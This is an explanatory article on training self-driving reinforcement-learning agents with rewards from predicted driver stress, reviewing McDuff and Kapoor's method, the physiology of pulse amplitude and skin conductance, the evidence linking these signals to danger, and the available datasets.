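# Training autonomous driving agents on predicted driver stress responses

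## Why use a driver's stress as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. To train a self-driving agent on predicted driver stress, researchers record people's physical reactions while they drive and train a neural network to predict them from the driver's view of the scene. They then reward the agent for reaching scenes in which the network predicts a calm driver. More commonly, researchers penalize the agent for crashing.

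*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), the founding paper, includes a recording that shows why a driver's bodily responses might help train a driving agent. A volunteer steered a simulated car through a maze while an optical sensor on one finger recorded the pulse as a wave. Between seconds 285 and 300, the driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall. The wave narrowed during this time because less blood was reaching the fingertip with each beat. The narrowing began before the impact, so the pulse signaled trouble while a collision detector would still have read zero.

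This is a single episode, chosen as an illustration. The driver was already swerving around another obstacle, so their pulse may have reacted to that obstacle rather than to the wall. This hardly matters for the method, because the stretch of driving was dangerous either way and the driver's body responded early.

### How an agent learns from reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the process as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number as its reward. In McDuff and Kapoor's maze, the state is the image from the car's camera, the action is one of a fixed set of steering angles, and the reward can be as simple as the car's current speed. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each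 state, and learning means improving that policy.

An episode is one run from a starting state to a final state. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives a collision in simulated navigation as an example of a final state, and McDuff and Kapoor also end the episode when the car hits something.

The agent tries to maximise all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

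R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the agent as more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1. Suppose a crash 50 steps ahead carries a penalty of 10 points. That penalty counts for about 6 points in the present decision if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.05 if γ is 0.9, which gives the agent almost no reason to slow down.

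McDuff and Kapoor trained their agent with a deep Q-network, a method that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues applied to video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes an image and estimates the discounted future reward for each possible action. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, and training corrects the estimates using random samples of stored experience.

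### Why crashes teach slowly

A collision penalty is a fixed negative reward for crashing. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes its simplest form, in which the safety part of the reward is a negative number when the car collides and zero at every other moment. Researchers call such a reward sparse because nearly every step returns the same uninformative value. A car that misses a wall by a few centimetres gets the same safety reward as one that stays well away from it. A slow scrape also gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty by hand, and its effect depends on how large the other rewards are.

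A reward can be dense, meaning it arrives at every step, without reflecting how close the car is to a crash. A reward for speed, for example, does not fall as the car approaches a wall, and may well be at its highest just before a bad crash.

The way a deep Q-network learns makes the shortage worse. Training moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The first crash therefore directly lowers only the estimate for the last action before it. The estimate for the action before that falls only when a later update carries the lower value back one step, and the steering mistake that caused the crash may be dozens of steps earlier. Neural networks generalize between similar images, which speeds this up. But the agent still has to work out from crashes which of many actions was at fault, a difficulty known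 as the credit-assignment problem.

An agent that learns to avoid crashes may later forget how. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep Q-networks keep returning to disastrous states even on toy problems. As the agent improves, crashes become rare and disappear from its store of recent experience. The network then trains almost entirely on safe driving, its estimates for dangerous states drift, and the agent repeats the old mistake. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them. A larger penalty does not solve this problem, because the network no longer trains on the examples to which the penalty applies.

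Their remedy was a danger signal learned without human physiological data. Each time the agent meets a catastrophe, the algorithm labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A second network, the "fear model", learns to distinguish the two, and its estimate of danger is then used to penalize the agent. The dangerous states are stored permanently so that they remain in training. This method gives a warning before the crash and helped on several Atari games, but the agent must fail before the fear model has any dangerous states to learn from, whereas a predictor trained on human drivers is ready before the agent's first episode.

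The argument for reducing crashes matters most for physical vehicles, because a crash in a simulator requires only a restart and some computing time. McDuff and Kapoor list the high cost of failure among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning in the real world, though they trained their own agent entirely in simulation.

### What the body adds

The sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for action under threat. It raises the heart rate, makes the interval between beats more regular and opens the sweat glands. It also diverts blood from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs, which narrows the pulse wave at the finger. Much of this happens with little or no conscious thought, so it can begin before the driver has thought the situation through.

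McDuff and Kapoor's central conjecture is that a driver's stress responses provide information about driving that a collision penalty cannot. The response varies continuously, so every frame of video gets its own value. It tends to come before an accident, and it also comes when the accident never happens, so a near miss scores worse than an easy stretch of road. They also suggest that the actions that lead to a crash often cause the stress too, which would help with credit assignment.

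McDuff and Kapoor draw some support from psychology. People with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, make poorer decisions, and changes in their reasoning ability do not fully explain why. This is decent evidence that bodily responses help people, but much weaker evidence that a number computed from a picture would help a program. Only an experiment with an agent can show whether it does. McDuff and Kapoor also accept that automatic responses are sometimes wrong and that emotion can harm decisions.

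The terms for the two kinds of reward also come from psychology. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, separates behaviour aimed at an externally supplied reward, such as a prize or a high grade, from behaviour that people engage in for its own sake. In the driving studies, the designer sets the extrinsic reward for the task, using speed, distance travelled, reaching a goal and a penalty for collisions. The intrinsic reward does not depend on the task, and in this method it comes from the predicted bodily response.

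Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that no sharp feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards and that reward signals lie along a continuum. Predicted stress is hard to place on it because it discourages much the same events as a collision penalty. McDuff and Kapoor have a practical reason for calling it intrinsic, since they could add the same trained network, unchanged, to three different driving tasks. But all of their data came from people looking for the exit of one maze, so calling the reward independent of the task partly assumes that the network's predictions hold in other tasks.

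### The method in four steps

1. Record drivers. Volunteers drive in a simulator while a sensor logs a bodily signal. The same computer clock stamps the signal and the video, so each frame has a bodily measurement to go with it.
2. Train a stress predictor. A neural network learns to take in a frame and output the response that a driver would be expected to show. In McDuff and Kapoor's version this is pulse amplitude, the height of each pulse wave, on a scale from 0 (stressed) to 1 (calm).
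3. Use the output as reward. At every step the predictor scores the agent's current camera image, and a calm prediction earns more than a stressed one. This stress reward joins the extrinsic reward in fixed proportions.
4. Train the agent. It drives, collects the combined reward and adjusts its policy, as in any other reinforcement learning.

The method needs volunteers only for the first step, because the trained predictor can then score as many frames as the agent produces. Earlier work instead fed live brain recordings to a learning agent. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, point out two drawbacks of that work: someone had to wear electrodes while the system ran, and the brain signal, a reaction to noticing an error, arrived only after the error. Their system follows the four steps above but uses a different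 brain response in place of the pulse, and the agent loses reward when the predicted response is strong.

The combined reward also keeps the agent moving. The stress reward alone gives it no reason to go anywhere, and predicted stress may be very low when the car is parked in an open space.

### Where the idea came from

Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor developed the method at Microsoft Research in Redmond. They released a preprint in 2018 and presented the paper as a poster at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting. The conference record's keywords include affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect and use human emotion. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had set a close precedent in 2018 by using viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws sketches. Their feedback was a social signal from an onlooker,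 whereas McDuff and Kapoor wanted the reaction of the person doing the task.

Before the conference, the researchers explained their motivation in a Microsoft blog post, *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of trials, whereas a person near a cliff edge becomes nervous without having to fall off first. The researchers ask what would follow "if machines had similar feedback systems". They also hypothesize that emotional intelligence is the key to machines that are more general and better aligned with human values, but an experiment with a simulated car in a maze is too narrow to test that.

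The preprint's subtitle was *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Rewards that Mimic the Human Nervous System*. For the conference, McDuff and Kapoor changed it to *Risk-Aversion in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Physiological Rewards*, and in the published paper they say they do not aim to model biological processes. The newer subtitle is more accurate, because the network contains no model of nerves, hormones or blood vessels. It maps an image to a number that correlated with a driver's pulse in the recordings. When the agent avoids a scene with a low predicted pulse amplitude, it is avoiding a low score, and nothing in the system corresponds to feeling afraid.

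### How it differs from copying drivers or asking them

Imitation learning also starts from recordings of people driving, but it trains a network to reproduce the steering and braking they chose in each situation. According to Zhuang and colleagues, its main weakness is that the training data contains too few failures, and the network has no example to copy when the car drifts into a situation the human drivers never entered. The stress method uses only what the drivers saw and how their bodies responded, and the agent finds its own actions by trial and error. Recordings of a clumsy driver can therefore be useful, because the frames leading up to a crash supply examples of high stress. An imitation learner given the same recordings would learn the steering that caused the crash.

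Using predicted stress as a reward only partly removes this weakness. The stress predictor is also trained only on data from places where human drivers went, so it has to extrapolate when an untrained agent goes elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more closely related to using stress as a reward. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, and a network trained on their answers supplies the reward. Both methods replace a hand-written reward with a learned one, but people comparing clips deliberately judge each whole clip after watching it, while a driver's bodily response is involuntary and comes moment by moment at the wheel.

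Zhuang and colleagues built a preference-based system to compare with their own. Three people judged 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, choosing the left clip, the right clip or "cannot tell", and the job took about ten hours. Bodily recordings remove the need to ask people such questions, but the same team had to exclude 12 of its 32 volunteers because of motion sickness in the virtual-reality headset or too little engagement with the driving.

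Preferences can express more than a stress predictor trained on pulse amplitude, which can capture only reactions that show up in the pulse. Someone comparing two clips can mark a car down for dawdling, blocking a junction or braking too late, regardless of their pulse.

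## What pulse amplitude and skin conductance reveal about danger

A pulse sensor on the finger measures how far the blood vessels in the skin have narrowed, and a pair of electrodes measures how much the skin is sweating. Both change when a driver feels threatened, but they also change for reasons unrelated to the road, and a driver can be in danger without feeling threatened. A stress reward is useful only to the extent that the signal is linked to danger. Most research on that link concerns skin conductance, although the founding study used pulse amplitude.

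### From a light on the finger to a number

The optical sensor shines light into the fingertip and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of it, so the reading rises and falls as each heartbeat pushes blood into the finger. Engineers call this technique photoplethysmography. McDuff and Kapoor placed their sensor on the index finger of the driver's non-dominant hand and took 51.6 readings a second, or about 40 per beat at a heart rate of 75 beats per minute.

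An algorithm then finds the peak of each wave, when the heartbeat has pushed the most blood into the fingertip, and measures its height. The peaks shrink under threat, even if the heart is beating faster, because sympathetic nerves tighten the muscle in the walls of the skin's small arteries. Psychologists and media researchers were already using this effect to measure emotional responses before McDuff and Kapoor used it in a driving simulator.

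Finally, McDuff and Kapoor rescaled the peak heights across each whole recording to run from 0 to 1. Raw heights are hard to compare between people because they depend partly on skin thickness and sensor pressure. But after rescaling, 0 is the weakest pulse in that driver's session, however mild the session was. Two of the four drivers found the task a little stressful and the other two very stressful, yet all four recordings cover the same range. If the lowest and highest readings set the ends of the scale, a single faulty reading can also squeeze all the others into a narrow band.

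The pulse signal is also coarser in time than the video. At 75 beats per minute, there is a new peak every 0.8 seconds. The simulator produced 20 frames a second, so each beat spans about 16 frames.

### From sweat to skin conductance

To measure skin conductance, researchers apply a low, constant voltage between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm, and record how easily current passes. Many papers call the result electrodermal activity or galvanic skin response. Benedek and Kaernbach (2010) write in *A continuous measure of phasic electrodermal activity* that the measure is popular partly because only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. Heart rate is harder to interpret because calming nerves also act on it. A burst of sympathetic activity makes the sweat glands release sweat, which makes the skin conduct better. Stronger bursts recruit more glands and raise conductance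 further.

A skin conductance recording has a level that drifts over minutes and, on top of it, fast responses that rise steeply and fall gradually. A driver with a high level may simply have sweaty hands, so researchers interested in particular events usually look at the fast responses.

The fast response lags behind the event. Benedek and Kaernbach explain that researchers conventionally attribute a response to an event if it comes 1 to 3 seconds afterwards, or, more loosely, 1 to 5 seconds, and often require it to exceed a small minimum such as 0.05 microsiemens. These limits date from pen-and-paper recording. Sjouwerman and Lonsdorf (2019), in *Latency of skin conductance responses across stimulus modalities*, checked them with digital equipment, using touches, sounds and images. They largely confirmed the limits, though their results suggest that the window could be narrower and may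 depend on which sense the event stimulates.

Skin conductance responds to an event after 1 to 5 seconds, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 to 69 metres in that time. If a researcher pairs each video frame with the skin conductance at the same instant, the response to a near miss is matched with footage of the road beyond it. Shifting the recording back by a few seconds corrects this on average, but the delay varies from one response to the next. Pulse amplitude also lags, because arteries take time to tighten.

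A delayed signal can still give early warning of a crash if the driver sees the hazard early enough. If an obstacle comes into view six seconds before impact and the driver's skin responds two seconds later, the response comes four seconds before the crash. With the same delay, if a child runs into the road one second before impact, the response comes one second after the car hits the child.

Hazards in quick succession cause a further problem, because the second response starts on the declining tail of the first. Researchers traditionally measure a response from the low point before it to its peak, which makes the second response look too small. Benedek and Kaernbach instead treat the whole recording as a sum of overlapping copies of one standard curve:

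conductance = (slow input + fast input) ∗ h

h(t) = e^(−t/2) − e^(−t/0.75)

Here h is the shape of the response to one burst of nerve activity, up to a scaling factor, and t is the time in seconds since the burst began. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, so each burst adds a copy of the curve scaled to the burst's size. The fast input represents the bursts, and the slow input is a mathematical convenience that accounts for the drifting level. With these starting values, which the method then adjusts for each person, the curve peaks after about 1.2 seconds and is still at nearly a quarter of its peak height at 5 seconds. Reversing the calculation recovers the bursts, which last less than two seconds on average and overlap much less than the original responses.

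### Sudden braking and close following

Researchers can test the link between skin conductance and danger by creating a hazard and measuring drivers' responses. In *Drivers' Skin Conductance Response Characteristics Research during Car-Following Process*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2020) had people follow another car in a simulator until it braked suddenly. The braking set off skin conductance responses in the drivers behind. Men, novices and younger drivers were more sensitive to it than women, experienced drivers and older drivers. The researchers hoped to find when a driver first perceives a risk, so that a collision warning could sound at that moment.

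This result shows that a driver's skin conductance can respond to a hazard before any collision, but not that it measures how dangerous the hazard is. When a car brakes without warning, the danger, the surprise or the need to act quickly could make the driver sweat.

*Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Dillen, 2019) comes closer to testing whether bodily responses grow with the degree of danger. Twenty people rode in a real automated car while the researchers varied how it accelerated and how closely it followed the car in front. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements, and asked the passengers about their comfort and anxiety. All the bodily responses were stronger when there was a car ahead, and stronger still when it was near. A car ahead also amplified the effects of acceleration and of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.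 Passengers responded more strongly to events that ended in a stop. Skin conductance helped to predict how comfortable or anxious the passengers said they were.

The effect of distance is the most useful finding for a stress reward because a simple collision penalty does not depend on distance.

Simulator studies have produced conflicting results, which Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) review in *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*. Morris, Erno and Pilcher (2017) found that people had a higher skin conductance level when an automated car drove in a risky mode than in a safe one. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) found no significant relationship between skin conductance level and discomfort, and thought that loose wristbands and hand movements might explain why. A year later, the same team expected heart rate to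 rise during uncomfortable moments but found that it fell, which they attributed to the body preparing for action. Researchers therefore cannot assume even the direction of a bodily response without checking it in the situation they are studying.

None of these experiments tested pulse amplitude. The evidence that it changes with danger on the road comes mainly from McDuff and Kapoor's four drivers and from what psychologists know about fear in general. The same branch of the nervous system controls arteries and sweat glands, so it is reasonable to expect them to respond similarly to threat, but nobody in this literature has checked this on a range of road hazards.

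### When drivers choose their own speed

In the early 1960s, Taylor measured the skin conductance of 12 drivers as each drove 100 km on roads near London. Across 40 stretches of road, average skin conductance had almost no correlation with average speed (r = −0.04), according to *What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018). Drivers were about as tense when they drove slowly through a busy shopping area, where police had recorded many accidents per kilometre, as when they drove fast on a country road with few accidents.

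Taylor's explanation was that drivers adjust their speed to keep the risk they feel roughly constant, slowing down on a dangerous road until it feels no worse than a safe one. At a steady rate of responses per minute, a driver going 20 km/h produces four times as many responses per kilometre as one going 80 km/h, because each kilometre takes four times as long. Tension per kilometre could therefore still be higher on the roads with more accidents.

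If Taylor was right, drivers are calm in a narrow street because they have slowed down. A network that receives only a still picture of the street would learn to predict low stress there, and would give the same good score to an agent that drives through at twice the speed. The designer could reduce this serious systematic error by also giving the network the car's speed.

Taylor acknowledged that skin conductance would also be constant if it had nothing to do with the risk of driving. He had some evidence against this, since skin conductance rose when drivers tried to squeeze between moving vehicles, but the averages could not show which explanation was right.

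Melman and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by taking away drivers' control over speed. In a simulator, 24 people steered a car 1.8 metres wide along lanes between 2.0 and 3.6 metres wide, with cones on both edges. In two of the three runs, the computer held the speed at 90 or 130 km/h. If drivers normally slow down to stay calm, they should become more tense on a narrow lane when they cannot slow down.

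The drivers' skin conductance barely changed with lane width. At 130 km/h, the car spent 26% of the time over the line on the narrowest lane, compared with 0.03% on the widest. The drivers' ratings of their own effort rose from 1.4 on the widest lane to 7.8 out of 10 on the narrowest. Average skin conductance was 7.43 microsiemens on the widest lane and 7.56 on the narrowest, a difference well within chance. It was no more sensitive to speed, and the faster component of skin conductance was little more sensitive. Individual drivers' levels were consistent from one run to the next, which suggests that the equipment was working.

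This is strong evidence against using average skin conductance to rank roads by difficulty. It is less informative about reactions to particular moments, because Melman and colleagues averaged each measure over 5.1 km and left out the transitions between lanes, where they thought a fast response was most likely. They also suggest that steering may have disturbed the electrodes on the palm and wrist. The drivers had little to fear, since hitting a cone produced only a red dot and a loud tone.

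### The 2025 Delft study

*Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals* (Scharringa, 2025) is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, based on an experiment by Siemens with a real car on a closed track in Germany. Thirty-two passengers rode in the car, which was presented as automated but controlled by an expert driver. Each passenger rode four laps through five situations, including roadworks, a pedestrian crossing and a car cutting in. The first and third laps were calm, and the second and fourth were aggressive. At the roadworks, for example, the car passed at 30 km/h and 20 metres away on the calm laps, and at 70 km/h and 10 metres away on the aggressive ones. After most situations, the passengers rated how safe and comfortable they had felt.

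Across all laps, skin conductance varied with both the driving style and the ratings. The correlations below come from models that account for differences between passengers. A negative correlation means the measure was higher when people felt less safe.

| Skin conductance measure | Aggressive style | Feeling safe during the ride | Feeling safe near the pedestrian, roadworks or car | Strongest acceleration or braking | Minimum distance to the object |
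|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of the fast component | 0.65 | −0.36 | −0.37 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Number of fast responses | 0.59 | −0.47 | −0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Average slow level | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Scharringa then analysed the calm and aggressive laps separately, and the significant correlations largely disappeared. Driving style had produced most of the association across the whole experiment, because aggressive laps made passengers sweat and give lower ratings. Among rides in the same style, a passenger's skin conductance was a poor indicator of which situations had felt worse.

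This does not prove that no finer link exists. Separating the styles halves the data and removes most of the variation in how the car moved, so a moderate correlation would be harder to detect. Many passengers also gave high ratings throughout, even on aggressive laps, which left little variation for skin conductance to explain. But an agent that already drives tolerably well needs this finer information to choose between similar ways of passing the same roadworks, and a signal that separates only gentle driving from rough driving cannot help it much.

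The last two columns of the table show that the fast responses rose with hard acceleration and braking but had almost no relationship with how close the car came to the object. This conflicts with Dillen's finding that the distance to the car ahead did matter. If the Delft passengers were reacting mainly to the car's movements, a predictor that uses only camera images would miss the main cause of their responses, because a single image shows how near the wall is but not how hard the car is braking.

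A neural network that Scharringa trained on skin conductance could tell calm from aggressive driving with 89% accuracy. The same kind of network predicted passengers' five-point ratings of safety during the ride correctly only 30% of the time, compared with 39% for always guessing the most common rating. Adjusting the network to each passenger with examples from their own ride raised its accuracy to 58%. This suggests that people differ considerably in how their skin reacts, how they use the rating scale, or both.

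The order of the laps also complicates the comparison. Skin conductance rose steadily from lap to lap, so Scharringa subtracted a straight line from each recording to remove the trend. Without this correction, the aggressive laps would have looked more stressful just because each followed a calm one. The return to calm driving on the third lap helps somewhat to separate the effect of driving style from that of lap order, but varying the order between passengers would have done this better.

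Scharringa's survey of earlier work also includes a finding by Mühl and colleagues that skin conductance was related to passengers' trust in the car on real roads but not in a simulator. A predictor trained only in simulation may therefore be learning from unusually weak reactions.

### Where stress and danger come apart

Some mismatches between stress and danger are random noise, which raises the signal in some scenes and lowers it in others, regardless of the danger, and averages out with enough recordings. A systematic error shifts the signal in the same direction every time a certain kind of scene occurs, so a predictor trained on more recordings learns the error more thoroughly.

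Hazards that drivers don't notice cause systematic errors in the predictor. A driver who hasn't seen a cyclist stays calm, but the camera may have captured the cyclist clearly, so the predictor learns to give a dangerous image a good score. Newcomb and Spurr (1984), in *Galvanic Skin Response As An Indicator Of Stress During Driving*, report that skin conductance responds even to things that drivers do not consciously notice. That would reduce the problem, but it would not help when the cyclist is outside the driver's field of view.

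Drivers also need to recognise a hazard once they have seen it. Kinnear and Stradling (2011), in *Young novice drivers and the development of somatic markers for risk*, measured skin conductance while hazards developed. New drivers with less than 1,000 miles of experience had anticipatory responses similar to those of learners, while those with more than 1,000 miles responded more like experienced drivers. Shi and colleagues found that novices were more sensitive, but their hazard was a car braking directly ahead, which anyone can recognise. A ball rolling out from between parked cars alarms only a driver who expects a child to follow it. Recordings from novices would probably teach a predictor to react too late to such scenes. McDuff and Kapoor largely avoided this problem by choosing drivers with at least seven years' experience.

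Habituation means that people react less to a threat they have met several times, although it is as dangerous as before. The weakening seems to happen in the nervous system, before the signal reaches the sweat glands. Benedek and Kaernbach cite experiments in which repeated electrical stimulation of the nerves did not produce significantly weaker responses. In Melman and colleagues' simulator, average heart rate fell from 80.6 beats per minute in the first run to 76.5 in the third, though getting used to the equipment may account for some of the drop. Habituation adds noise if drivers meet the scenes in random order, but if they all reach the same part of the route late in the session, it makes that part look safer than it is.

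Skin conductance rises with emotional arousal of any kind, so a driver enjoying a fast, empty road may produce the same reading as a frightened one. An agent trained on these readings would be systematically and wrongly penalized for driving that people find thrilling. A designer may not mind if this slows the agent down, but the penalty would depend on the driver's enjoyment, and it would be missing for a driver who finds the same speed boring.

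Mental workload can also raise skin conductance. Parking in a tight space takes concentration but carries little risk of injury, so if the predictor scores effort as danger, it would systematically discourage the agent from parking. The size of this error is unclear. In a study by Melman and colleagues, drivers reported far more effort on narrow lanes, but their average skin conductance barely changed.

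Hand movement can add systematic error to both pulse amplitude and skin conductance, because drivers move their hands most when they turn, swerve or correct a mistake. Bhide and colleagues cite evidence that muscle contraction affects skin conductance, and movement can disturb an optical pulse sensor by changing how it presses on the finger. As a result, bends can look more stressful than straight roads even when they are no more dangerous. Movement could also have contributed to the pulse narrowing that McDuff and Kapoor recorded before a collision, if the driver was gripping the controls with the hand that wore the sensor.

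Heat makes drivers look more stressed by their skin conductance and calmer by their pulse amplitude. Sweating cools the body, so a warm cabin raises skin conductance, as stress does. Warmth also widens the arteries in the skin, which increases pulse amplitude, whereas stress reduces it. A constant temperature matters little once the researcher has rescaled each recording. Random temperature changes add noise, and a cabin that warms steadily through the session creates a systematic error in the last scenes.

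Passengers and drivers can react differently to the same road. Bhide and colleagues point out that passengers may perceive more risk because they cannot intervene and may not understand what the car is about to do. Unlike the driver, they learn that the car is braking only when it slows. This systematic difference limits how much the Dillen and Delft results can support a method that records drivers. It also matters for the finished vehicle, whose occupants will all be passengers. A predictor trained on drivers may give a good score to a late, hard stop that would frighten a passenger.

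## Recordings of driver stress

To train a stress predictor, researchers need video of the road and a bodily signal recorded at the same time. Many datasets contain drivers' bodily signals, but most of those described below have no video of the road. Where researchers did film the road, they usually left the footage out of the public download. Anyone who wants to repeat McDuff and Kapoor's experiment will probably have to record new drivers.

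### What a usable dataset needs

The camera has to face forward because the agent will later receive the same kind of view. Its clock also has to match the sensor's. If the clocks differ by two seconds and the video runs at 20 frames a second, each frame is paired with the reading for a frame 40 places away. The body also takes time to respond to an event, and researchers need to know both this delay and the clock difference before they can shift the signal back to line up with the video.

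Healey and Picard (2005), in *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, warned that none of the physiological signals they measured reacted quickly enough to help control a vehicle automatically. A stress predictor avoids this problem once it is trained, because it then needs only the current image.

The recording also has to include enough dangerous moments. If an hour of driving contains ten near misses of five seconds each, they make up 1.4% of the frames, so a network that learned nothing about them could still have a low average error.

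Several drivers are necessary because people's bodies react differently. For *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues recorded four men supervising a partly automated Toyota Prius on public highways. Each wore a wristband that measured pulse and skin conductance. Networks trained on one man's signals identified his level of awareness with 93% accuracy, while networks trained on several men reached only 54%. The 93% is probably inflated, because the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows that started every 3 seconds, then divided the windows at random between training and testing. A test window could therefore share 27 seconds with a training window. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on one or two drivers.

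### Four drivers in a maze

McDuff and Kapoor recruited two men and two women, aged 31 to 37, who had been driving for 7 to 20 years. Each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a maze in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles. On a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal", two rated the task "a little" stressful and two "a lot".

The recordings contain 101,734 frames at 20 frames a second, or 85 minutes of driving. The frame count overstates the amount of training data, because each heartbeat gives only one pulse height. At 75 beats per minute, the four drivers would have produced about 6,400 pulse heights in total, and neighbouring ones are likely to be similar.

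The dataset's best feature is its timing, because with a shared computer clock the only delay to correct is in the body's response. The agent later drove in the same simulator, so the predictor's input did not change from real to rendered scenery.

The drivers did hit walls, but McDuff and Kapoor do not report how often. They describe a maze of walls and ramps, with no pedestrians or other traffic, so the predictor could not learn how people react to either. The task may also have caused stress that has little to do with safety. A driver who has been lost for 15 minutes and turns into another dead end is close to a wall and probably frustrated. The network cannot determine from the pulse alone whether the wall or the frustration narrowed the driver's arteries.

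McDuff and Kapoor do not mention a public release of the recordings.

### AffectiveROAD

AffectiveROAD is the closest equivalent from real roads. Neska El Haouij and colleagues published it in 2018, and *Predicting Driver Self-Reported Stress by Analyzing the Road Scene* (Bustos, Elhaouij and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Nine people made 13 drives around Tunis on a 31 km route that mixed city streets with highway. Six drove it once, and the other three drove it seven times between them. A session took about 85 minutes, including 30 minutes of rest. Cameras filmed the road and the inside of the car, and the full set contains 676.3 minutes of video.

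The drivers wore a wristband on each arm and a chest belt, which recorded skin conductance, heart rate, breathing and other signals. The wristbands, the same model that Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues used, sample the pulse wave 64 times a second and skin conductance 4 times a second.

The dataset also includes an observer's rating of stress. During the drive, the observer sat in the back seat and moved a slider on a laptop between 0 (not stressful) and 1 (extremely stressful), judging both how complex the scene was and how stressed the driver seemed. Later, the driver watched the video alongside the score and could change the score at any point. Bustos and colleagues trained their networks on this corrected score because they considered it cleaner than the physiological signals.

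The label has a serious weakness as the basis for a stress reward because the observer was partly rating the scene. A network that predicts the rating from video is therefore partly learning to copy the observer's opinion of the same scene. This is probably easier than predicting a bodily response, and success at it is weak evidence that the bodily response is predictable.

The drivers' corrections also varied in quality. Drivers made them on different days, and two who repeated the route may have corrected their first drive after their second, when they could have confused the two. Bustos and colleagues used only each person's first drive, to avoid the effects of getting used to the route.

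When Bustos and colleagues divided the scores into three classes, about 55% of the recording counted as high stress, 33% as medium and 12% as low. Busy city streets dominated the high class, so a high score on this label does not mean danger. Pedestrians were more common than average in the low-stress images, because people were walking around an area where the car was parked or moving slowly. A predictor trained on these images could learn to associate pedestrians with low stress, and a reward based on its predictions would then not encourage an agent to slow down for them.

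The public release on the MIT Affective Computing group's data page includes the bodily signals, the road type and the stress label, but not the road video. Bustos and colleagues got the videos from CEA-LinkLab, a research laboratory, so other researchers might be able to get them by asking.

### The Boston drives

AffectiveROAD's design came from Healey and Picard's earlier experiment in Boston. Their drivers followed a route of more than 20 miles through the city and along a highway, with 15 minutes of rest at each end. Six people drove once and three others drove seven times each on different days, for a total of 27 drives. Sensors measured skin conductance on the left hand and left foot, as well as heart activity, breathing and muscle tension in the shoulder. There was no pulse sensor on the finger, so the data cannot be used to train a predictor of pulse amplitude.

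Cameras filmed the driver's face and the road. For 16 of the drives, two people went through the video second by second and counted possible signs of stress, such as stops, turns, bumps and glances to the side. Healey and Picard turned these counts into a stress score, spreading the effect of each event over 100 seconds to allow for anticipation and slow recovery. Across the 16 drives, skin conductance correlated best with this score, followed by measures of heart rate. This supports using skin conductance to indicate how demanding a stretch of road is. The result provides little evidence about the response to a particular near miss, because the score blurs each event over 100 seconds.

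Several features of the experiment would cause problems for a stress predictor. Healey and Picard did not align the video and sensor clocks to within a few seconds, so the error could be longer than the 1.4 seconds they give as the typical delay for skin conductance. During the rest periods, the drivers sat in a garage with their eyes closed, so their calm was unrelated to what the camera could see. Needing the toilet made one driver agitated during the second rest.

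The footage is not public, so it cannot be used to fix these problems. *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers* (Healey, 2008) released 17 drives on PhysioNet, a free archive of medical recordings. The release contains only signal files, which total 108.7 megabytes for roughly 20 hours of recording, and it omits the stress ratings. A marker in the recordings distinguishes city, highway and parking, but it is far too coarse to replace the view of the road.

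### New recordings from simulators

Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*, studied a much larger group than McDuff and Kapoor did and measured both pulse and skin conductance. Their usable data come from 31 people in 44 sessions. The volunteers steered with one hand and wore the finger and palm sensors on the other, which reduces interference from hand movements. The researchers staged events at known times, including 15 crashes, 14 explosions in the opposite lane and 34 episodes in which the car ahead drove erratically or braked suddenly. They also tried to annoy people with slow vans, roadworks and a timer.

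Annoyances produced surprisingly detectable responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.785 at distinguishing bodily signals after the delivery van event from those at quieter times, and 0.736 for the crash. Its scores for sudden braking and fog were not significantly better than chance. A stress reward based on these responses might therefore penalize an agent more for waiting behind a van than for following too closely behind a car that brakes.

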